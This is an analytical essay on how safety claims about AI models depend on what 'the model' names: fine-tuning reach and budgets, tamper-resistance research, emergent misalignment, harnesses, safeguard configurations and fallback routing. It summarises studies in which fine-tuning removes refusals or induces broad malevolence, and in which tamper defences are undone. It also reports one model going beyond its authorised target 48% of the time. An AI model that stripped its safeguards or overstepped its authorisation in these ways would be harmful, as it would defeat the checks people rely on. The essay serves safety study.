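On the view that context decides what the name refers to, the tester should have stated which configuration she tested and how long she expected the name to keep referring to it. She could have given the date and the identifier, but only OpenAI could have told her whether the configuration was about to change. Her claim was unbound for any period that included the update. If she had stated its limits, it would have covered only a few days in April.

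If a provider changes only the serving software, the weights stay the same, so the first three views agree that "the model" still refers to what it did before. The remaining question is whether "could" covers the new running conditions. Only someone who takes the claim to be about a whole configuration has to say that its subject no longer exists.

A change of routing causes more trouble for the view that the name refers to whatever weights carry it, because two customers can then reach different weights under the same name at the same time. The function n, which returned one set of weights for each time and situation, must now also depend on the request, and the claim is true only if it holds for every request. On the fixed view, a claim about the weights a covers only the requests that reach a, and customers usually can't tell whether theirs do.

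## Fine-tuning access and what "could" includes

People other than the provider can also replace one set of weights with another. If Orrery's developer publishes a, anyone can download it and train it further. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can pay to have a trained on their own data. Suppose a refuses every request for X, but a student with a rented graphics card can fine-tune it in one afternoon to produce weights that comply. It isn't obvious whether this makes "the model could never do X" false.

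### An argument that fine-tuning is irrelevant

Someone who reads the claim strictly can argue that it is still true:

1. "The model" refers to one thing at the launch and keeps referring to that thing, whatever happens to the name.
2. That thing can't survive a change in its numbers, so a fine-tune of it is something else.
3. "The model could never do X" is false only if the thing referred to does X itself in some admitted circumstance.
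4. So a fine-tune that does X never makes the claim false, however easy it was to make.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to accept because the company could truthfully keep repeating its claim on the page where students download the file.

On the view that "the model" means whatever carries the product name, premise 1 is false, but the student's fine-tune can then count against the company's claim only if it carries that name. If she calls it Sextant, the claim about Orrery stays true. If she uploads it as "Orrery Unlocked", her choice of file name may have made the claim false, although the danger to the public is the same in both cases.

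On the lineage view, premise 2 is false because a lineage continues through further training, just as someone remains the same person through an education. Defenders of this view must then say whether a third party's fine-tune is a later stage of Orrery or a separate model derived from it. The European Commission's one-third rule doesn't answer this question because its purpose is to allocate legal duties.

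On the fixed view, premises 1 and 2 are both true. A defender can still reject premise 3 by holding that "could" covers both what a does and what people can make from it. On the view that context decides, premise 3 is true of some documents and false of others. In a report on prompt tests, "could" plausibly covers only prompts. On a download page, readers have good reason to read it more broadly, so the company should say which it means.

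### Doing X and being made into something that does X

"This checkpoint can do X" and "someone can train this checkpoint into something that does X" are different claims. A steel bar can't slice bread, but a smith can make it into a knife that does. An auditor can test the first claim by sending prompts to the checkpoint, but to test the second she has to train the checkpoint and then send prompts to the results.

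The difference is less clear for weights than for steel, because engineers can also change a model's behaviour by steering it. They add a fixed set of numbers to the model's intermediate results while it runs, without changing the stored weights. Researchers have used steering to study emergent misalignment, the broad malevolence that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered models that nobody had fine-tuned to misbehave and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports up to 45.4% from a similar intervention. Blocking the same internal pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify something already in the original weights.

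When the engineers steered the original weights, the file kept the same hash, so one can say that those weights did X under unusual running conditions. But an engineer could get the same answers by storing the numbers added during steering in the file, and on the strict view she would then have a different set of weights. It would be odd for a safety claim to depend on where she keeps those numbers, so a developer should either include both procedures in the claim or exclude both.

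### Weights within reach of a budget

Let B be a budget, meaning a limit on data and compute. Reach(a, B) is the set of all weights that someone can obtain from a by further training within B. It includes a itself, because one can spend nothing. If R covers only ways of using a given set of weights, we can restate the safety claim as:

∀s∈Reach(a, B) ∀w∈R ∀t ¬X(s, t, w)

In words, no weights that anyone can obtain from a within B would do X at any time in any admitted situation. "The model" can still rigidly name a, but the claim about a is now that nobody can, within B, turn it into something that does X.

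Suppose a safety claim about a model with weights *a* covers all the weights someone could reach by fine-tuning *a* within a budget *B*. With a budget of zero, the claim covers only *a*, which is the fixed reading. Raising *B* never removes weights from this set, so the claim gets harder to satisfy as *B* grows. If *B* is large enough to train a model from scratch, someone can overwrite *a* completely and reach almost any weights with the same architecture. Chisholm's argument about small tolerable differences led to a similar result, but here the budget limits how many changes can accumulate.

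Suppose the company publishes Orrery after leaving certain specialist material out of its training data. A fine-tune of *a* does *X* only if it has been trained on at least 40,000 documents of that kind, and that training costs $3,000.

| Budget | Do any weights within reach do X? | Restated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | True |
| 2,000 documents and $500 | No | True |
| 2,000 documents and $50,000 | No | True |
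| 50,000 documents and $5,000 | Yes | False |

A company that announced only that its testers had spent $50,000 without getting X would give a false impression, because the testers were short of documents, not money. The budget stated in a claim needs to cover both money and documents.

Budgets also add up. If someone can get from a to e within B₁, and from e to f within B₂, then f is in Reach(a, B₁ + B₂). Suppose an enthusiast trains a on 39,000 of the documents and publishes the result, e, which doesn't yet do X. The next person needs only 1,000 more to get a model that does. The claim about a at 2,000 documents is still true, but it no longer offers any protection, because people can start from e. Once somebody publishes a fine-tune that does X, everyone else only has to download it.

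*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence called Booster worked against a limited fine-tuning attack but failed against a full-strength one. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. After an attack of at most 64 training steps, with 2% harmful data, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56 without Booster and 0.07 with it. After full-strength fine-tuning, the defended model scored at least 0.82. Each of the 21 open models in the main comparison scored above 0.74 under at least one attack that lowered its score on a general test by no more than a tenth.

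### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the most dangerous fine-tunes they could of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released its weights in August 2025. In effect, they specified B by imagining an adversary who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

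They trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward better answers. They trained one fine-tune to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. Others were also trained on biology with a web browser or cybersecurity with a computer terminal.

On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. The biology fine-tune scored higher than the experts on these questions but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tune scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own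 biology tests and lower on the others. In cybersecurity, training on 264 practice challenges produced no clear gain on professional-level ones, and no model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints.

The score of zero shows that a refusal can reveal little about what is within reach. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence, because the researchers tried only some of the weights in Reach(a, B), and others may cross the threshold. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and that restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. But few adversaries could match OpenAI's training methods.

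The study also shows how easily the referent of a claim can shift. The fine-tunes came from a near-final checkpoint, not from the weights OpenAI released, though Wallace and colleagues say that the two have similar capabilities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, even with robust fine-tuning, "gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability". Here "gpt-oss-120b" refers to fine-tunes that OpenAI never released. The sensible interpretation is that nothing OpenAI managed to make from the model reached "High".

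Such studies are rare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Fine-tunes that go wrong by accident

People can also make a fine-tune that does X without meaning to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions Betley's team picked afterwards as interesting, but 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

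Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. A very small amount of fine-tuning can therefore turn well-behaved weights into badly behaved ones, or the reverse.

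Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with over a million responses in all. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one of two training runs. The two runs used the same training budget but different random seeds, so one fine-tune that doesn't cause misalignment is poor evidence about the other fine-tunes someone could make.

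The length of training also affected misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 without measurable misalignment, and then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs in which open models became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem in five while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can treat emergent misalignment as an avoidable result of training for too long. A claim about every member of Reach(a, B) must still cover the models of careless customers who train for too long.

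Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds up, an auditor could test the original weights and get some warning of how fine-tuned versions would behave, without making them all.

These results matter to the hospital's purchasing officer if his staff want to fine-tune Orrery on discharge letters. His staff don't intend to misuse it, so an assurance that covers only malicious fine-tuning is of little use to him. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

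### Weights built to resist modification

Developers can try to make X harder to reach. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples, but that even the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

Filtering the training data looked more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more than models with defences added after training. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. It differs from refusal because an attacker has to supply missing knowledge instead of unlocking what the model already knows.

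Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rely on the fact that two files can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, might output u × v × x. The output is x both when u = v = 1 and when u = 10 and v = 0.1. But a small training step of a given size changes the product u × v in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so the second file learns about fifty times faster.

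Rosati and colleagues rescaled one of O'Brien's filtered models in a similar way, without changing its outputs. After 293 training steps on questions about hazardous biology, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rescaling. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once one allows for such changes. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the rescaled model scored 54.0% on questions outside the training set while the unfiltered one scored 60.0%, and 293 steps is a small fraction of the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

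The result also bears on what "the model" refers to. On Chalmers's definition, a file and its rescaled copy are one model. That causes no problem for claims about prompts, but it does for claims about fine-tuning, because one file may reach X within 300 steps when the other doesn't. A developer who measures budgets in steps should therefore identify the file by its hash. But rescaling takes only a single pass over some of the weights, so an attacker can use almost no compute to convert a file that fine-tunes slowly into one that fine-tunes quickly. If B allows for that, the two files have nearly the same reach.

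Defences against further training may face a more general limit. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed a defence that slows further training without changing a model's outputs. They also proved that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of such defences, including their own, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

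Other researchers suppress unwanted knowledge during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, then regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of them. At about one billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text.

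These budgets are small in dollar terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing filtering costs more for larger models, but puts the cost of reversing a safeguard of this kind at less than $100. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining suitable data would hinder attackers.

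### Who decides which fine-tunes carry the name

How much of Reach(a, B) matters to a customer depends on who can train the weights and who names the results.

| Access | Who can make fine-tunes | Who controls which ones carry the name |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | Anyone with a copy | In practice, whoever publishes the fine-tune |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | Customers, within the provider's rules | The provider, for identifiers on its service; customers, for their own products |
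| No access to fine-tuning | Only the provider | The provider |

People who modify released weights can give the result any name. Wallace and colleagues cite two altered versions of models from DeepSeek's R1 family. Perplexity called one "R1-1776", and the other was sold as "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B Uncensored". A developer might use a licence or a trademark to object to a name, but it can't recall the files. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer of a published model should therefore make its safety claim about every model that people could make from the weights, whatever they call it.

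A provider that runs a fine-tuning service can set B itself by limiting how much data customers submit and how long training lasts. It can also test each fine-tune before serving it, so it can make a commitment about every model it serves, much as Orrery's developer could commit to testing each release. Screening the data alone isn't enough, because data that looks harmless can still make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The trained model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

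If customers cannot fine-tune a, a claim about prompts covers everything they can do to it. The provider can still train a into b and put b behind the same name, so the purchasing officer's worry about July remains. If someone steals the weights, they can fine-tune a just as they could if the weights had been released, but the public may not know about the theft.

### Is the claim too strong for any model to meet?

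Casper and colleagues point out that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. The claim that no weights obtainable from a would ever do X is therefore false of every model capable enough to be worth discussing. A regulator who required this claim to be true would have to reject all such models, including those that make X no easier than it was before.

The budget answers this objection. Each choice of B gives a definite claim, which is refuted if one team gets X using less than B. Similarly, a manufacturer can say that a safe withstands ordinary tools for thirty minutes without saying that nobody will ever open it. B also has a natural upper limit, which is the resources needed to train a model from scratch. Both Wallace and colleagues and the February 2026 paper by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers with those resources, since such attackers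 don't need a.

One can also ask for the smallest budget at which the claim fails. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define a similar measure, the "hitting time", as the number of training steps an attack takes to bring the model's error on the target task below a chosen level. For a family of attacks, the relevant figure is the hitting time of the fastest one. Testing can only give an upper bound on this figure. If testers get X in 800 steps, the true figure is 800 or less, but if they fail after 800, a better attack might still succeed in 50. A guarantee would need a proof that no attack is faster, and the paper shows that measuring how much harmful information the weights contain is not enough to provide one.

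Testable claims of this kind can still offer little assurance if the budget B is too low. "Nobody can get X from these weights for less than $20" might be true and precise, but a plausible attacker could spend more than that. A developer should set B at what such an attacker could afford and state it in training operations and tokens of data, because a dollar buys more computing every year. The developer should also say who searched for a way to get X and when.

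How much a failed claim matters also depends on what else people can download. If attackers can already get X from another published model within the same budget, releasing a adds little to the danger. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison a good deal of weight and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public. They did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. They also warned against relying on the comparison alone, because several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

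## Scaffolds, safeguards and routing around the same weights

Even if nobody ever trains Orrery's weights again, what people get from them can still change a great deal. The weights only turn an input into an output, while other software assembles the input, checks the output and sometimes sends the request to different weights.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both from September 2026.

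The scores come from different harnesses. A game takes many requests, and the weights store nothing from one request to the next, so each request has to include whatever Astra needs from earlier turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction.

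| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores compare maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At equal effort, the Adapter's advantage ranges from 36 points at maximum to about 80 at low. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

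If "Astra" names a set of weights s, then "Astra scores 62.7%" and "Astra scores 99.9%" are both true. They would contradict each other if a score were a property of the weights alone, like file size. We can avoid the contradiction by treating a score as a function, score(s, h, e), where h is the harness and e is the effort. "Astra scores N" is then incomplete until we specify h and e, just as a claim about what a model "could" do is incomplete until we specify which circumstances count.

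One way to complete a claim about a model's benchmark score is to name the harness. ARC Prize now labels each leaderboard result with its harness because it thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Adapter shows how well a model does with its own provider's tools. Another way is to take the score to be the best one over some range of harnesses. OpenAI's launch claim that Astra saturates the benchmark at 99.9% makes sense on this reading.

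A claim that a model "could never" do something should be tested against its best score. Someone who had seen only the Standard results might have said that Astra could never solve nine tenths of these games. If R, the set of admitted circumstances, includes the Adapter, a single run at 99.9% refutes this, however low the other scores are.

The 99.9% is a score for the weights and the Adapter together, because the weights can't play a turn without some harness. The Adapter arguably still shows what the weights can do, since it only keeps reasoning that the same weights produced. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. Astra built maze solvers and search programs for individual games, and ARC Prize says those results show the combined performance of the model and its tools. Results from the other two harnesses are also combined performance,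 though those harnesses contribute less. TNW's headline makes the opposite mistake, since a harness without a model would score nothing.

Leaving out the harness has already misled readers. According to TNW, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gap of 92 points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much Sol gained from retained reasoning and compaction. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

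### Are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the same model?

The same weights can be released as two products with different safeguards, just as they can get different scores in different harnesses. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests, confirms that their weights are identical.

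Call those weights m, and suppose that both names refer to them:

1. Fable 5.1 is m.
2. Mythos 5.1 is m.
3. So Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1.
4. Fable 5.1 refuses to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in software.
5. So Mythos 5.1 refuses to write exploits.

The conclusion is false. In Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. The argument is valid by Leibniz's Law if "refuses" ascribes a property to m itself. So either the names don't both refer to m, or "refuses" in step 4 doesn't describe m.

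The simpler solution is to take the names to refer to configurations. Anthropic's system card describes Fable and Mythos as "two configurations" of a large language model. "The same model" then means that they have the same weights, much as two houses can have the same floor plan without being one house.

The other solution is to keep m as the referent and identify what does the refusing. Anthropic explains that a probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags any traffic that seems related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then checks the flagged traffic, and its result and the probe's together determine whether the traffic is blocked. So "Fable refuses" is like "I am parked out back", which describes the speaker's car.

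Quine's Giorgione example fits even better. Giorgione and Barbarelli were the same painter. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli", because "so called" refers to whichever name is in the sentence. Similarly, the name in a request to Anthropic determines which safeguards apply. If "Fable 5.1 refuses" means that m refuses when people reach it under the name Fable 5.1, the sentence is true, but it doesn't follow that m refuses when people reach it as Mythos 5.1.

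Neither solution fits everything Anthropic has written. Anthropic says in the summary of its system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. Later in the card, it says that Fable performs almost the same on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The first statement is true of the weights and the second is true of the service, so the name "Fable 5.1" seems to refer to a different thing in each.

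"Mythos 5.1" doesn't name a single configuration either. Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. Anthropic also ran one set of behavioural tests with every classifier on except those for cyberattacks. For life scientists with access to Mythos 5.1, the safeguards for other fields stay on. The system card addresses this by stating which configuration was evaluated in each section.

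Reporters have had the same difficulty. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article on the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the two models "identical, except" for a difference in Fable, but strictly identical models can't differ. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) avoids the problem by saying the *underlying* model is the same.

Some refusals come from the weights, because training makes a model decline certain requests. If m declines an input as Fable, it will also decline the same input as Mythos. Developers can often tell these refusals from a classifier's. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response labeled "refusal", with the policy area concerned. An auditor who reports that Orrery refused 10,000 requests should count the two kinds separately, because a filter's refusals are no evidence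 of what the weights would do without it.

### When other weights answer

On most interfaces, Anthropic uses fallback, passing a flagged Fable 5.1 request to another model, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* tells customers to expect a refusal, after which a developer can resend the request. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted substitutes. The same question to "Fable 5.1" may therefore get an answer on one interface and a refusal on another, with m generating neither the answer nor the refusal.

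Fallback also affects test scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic notes that on most benchmarks, when safeguards interrupted Fable, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 completed the biology tasks, which probably lowered Fable's scores. Opus may also have produced some of the successes counted in those scores.

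Outside testers can get mixed results in the same way. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets a tester name up to three fallback models, according to its documentation. If a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to the next model on the list. A results file for Fable 5 could then contain answers from Opus 4.8, and a reader who attributes every answer to Fable 5 would draw wrong conclusions about both models.

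When Anthropic ran its behavioural tests on Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on, several scores got slightly worse because the substitute models were less well aligned than m. Fallback can still make a system safer in another respect, because the substitutes were also less able to help anyone do serious harm.

A router goes further and chooses among models for every request, even when nothing is wrong. Microsoft offers one that weighs a prompt's complexity against cost and performance, and sends easy prompts to smaller, cheaper models. Developers call it as they would call a single model such as GPT-5. According to Microsoft, the November 2025 version added nine models to the pool, including some of Anthropic's. Microsoft also says that deprecated models are "replaced transparently", meaning that customers who turn on automatic updates don't have to change their code. The models can therefore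 be replaced under an unchanged name, though Microsoft tells customers in its documentation to expect this.

Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so customers can audit the router's choices afterward (InfoQ, 2026). But the hospital's purchasing officer can't find out in advance which model will answer his staff. Microsoft recommends that anyone who needs the same model every time bypass the router and deploy that model directly.

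### Does "the model" refer to anything behind a router?

Suppose the company sells Orrery as a router over two sets of weights, and promises that "the model behind Orrery never does X". On Russell's analysis, "the model behind Orrery" requires that there be exactly one such model, and there are two. The promise then has two possible meanings:

- Exactly one model is behind Orrery, and it never does X. This is false, however safe both models are.
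- It is never the case that exactly one model is behind Orrery and does X. This is true, however dangerous both models are.

A customer learns nothing about X from either meaning, so it is more charitable to take "the model" to refer to the whole system. Microsoft's usage supports this reading, since Microsoft calls the router itself a "deployable AI chat model". But the phrase could also refer to the router's own weights, which it has because Microsoft trained it to make its choices. A claim that *those* weights could never write an exploit is true but useless, because they don't write any of the answers.

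We can state the claim about the system exactly. Let ρ(q) be the weights that the router chooses for request q. For single answers, and leaving out dates and other conditions, the system never does X if and only if:

∀q ¬X(ρ(q), q)

Each model doesn't have to avoid X on every request. A model may be willing to write exploits but never receive a request for one, which is roughly what Fable's safeguards try to achieve with m. An auditor who tests that model directly will find X and one who tests it through the router won't, but both can be right.

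The formula doesn't cover tasks with several steps. Microsoft says that its router can pick a different model for each step of an agent's work. One model might find a flaw in software and another might turn it into an attack, although neither would have done both. Ruling that out requires testing the system on whole tasks.

A related question is what the user is talking to when a system hands a conversation from one model to another, which Beckmann and Butlin call "model change." Chalmers says the user talks to a thread, a series of model runs in which each takes over the conversation from the last. On this view, a user whose chat falls back from Fable to Opus halfway through has one interlocutor throughout. Beckmann and Butlin count two, one for each model. They argue that a running model passes detailed internal information from token to token, much more than the transcript preserves, and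 they think this is a better basis for counting. For a safety claim, though, Chalmers's thread is the more useful unit, because a user who gets half of a dangerous procedure from each model has the whole procedure.

### Is safety a property of models?

In March 2024, before any of these products existed, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that with few exceptions we can't answer safety questions about a model on its own. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may only say that a deadline is near, and the harm lies in the linked page, which the model never sees. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

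1. A model can respond only to what it receives.
2. A marketer and a criminal can send it the same request, word for word.
3. So it can't treat them differently.
4. Its answer does harm in one case and not in the other.
5. So training the model can't stop the criminal without also stopping the marketer.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. They say this applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They make exceptions for content that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown consented.

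Anthropic's later practice supports much of this. A request for an exploit doesn't show whether the sender defends networks or attacks them, so the company checks who the customer is and applies different safeguards to the same weights depending on the answer. The false alarms that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted have also appeared, and Anthropic accepts that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless work.

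Narayanan and Kapoor's example of biological weapons is less convincing now. They argued that the alarming information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work, though they granted that AI might help with that too. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A developer has to measure how much help a model could give, which depends heavily on its weights, before it can tell what defences are necessary.

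Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, since they were asking what a safety question is about, not where to act, and never called work on models useless. Similarly, it makes sense to fit a car with better brakes even though the safety of a journey also depends on the road and the driver.

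The difference matters more for published weights. Anyone who downloads them can leave out the developer's filters and account checks, so any safeguards the developer wants to include with the file have to be in the weights, and fine-tuning may remove even those.

### Properties of weights, configurations and deployments

Most of the properties in these disputes can be sorted by what has to stay constant for the property to stay constant. A property belongs to the weights if it can't change while the weights stay the same. If it can, but can't change while the whole configuration stays the same, it belongs to the configuration. If it could change even then, it belongs to the deployment, which includes the users, their purposes and the defences around them.

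| Belongs to | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same number of learned parameters | Only different weights |
| Configuration | Fable 5.1 blocks requests for exploits | A new filter or fallback rule |
| Deployment | An email written by the model defrauds someone | A different sender, recipient or email scanner |

We can turn a property of a configuration into a property of the weights by including the configuration in its description. Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness, but we can ascribe to its weights the property of scoring 62.7% *in the Standard harness at maximum effort*. So someone who thinks "the model" always names weights can accept every result above, as long as each sentence states the conditions. This reading becomes strained with fallback, because "scores 55.8% with production safeguards" may credit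 m with tasks that Opus completed.

A comparison between models should give the test conditions for both. OpenAI says that in one test GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI gives Sol's configuration in that sentence but not Astra's. If Astra had its safeguards on, the improvement might be due to them and not to the new weights.

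Even reassuring evidence about weights doesn't automatically apply to a configuration. A system whose weights contain no information about nerve agents could still pass on a recipe that its search tool finds. A good result for a configuration is also weak evidence about its weights, which is why Anthropic turned the safeguards off to assess the cyber risk from m.

Orrery's launch claim about novices and nerve agents involves both a configuration and a deployment. The auditor can test whether Orrery gives out the instructions, which depends on its configuration. But a novice's success with them also depends on the novice, the laboratory and the supply of chemicals, so the company can't establish that part of its claim by testing Orrery alone.
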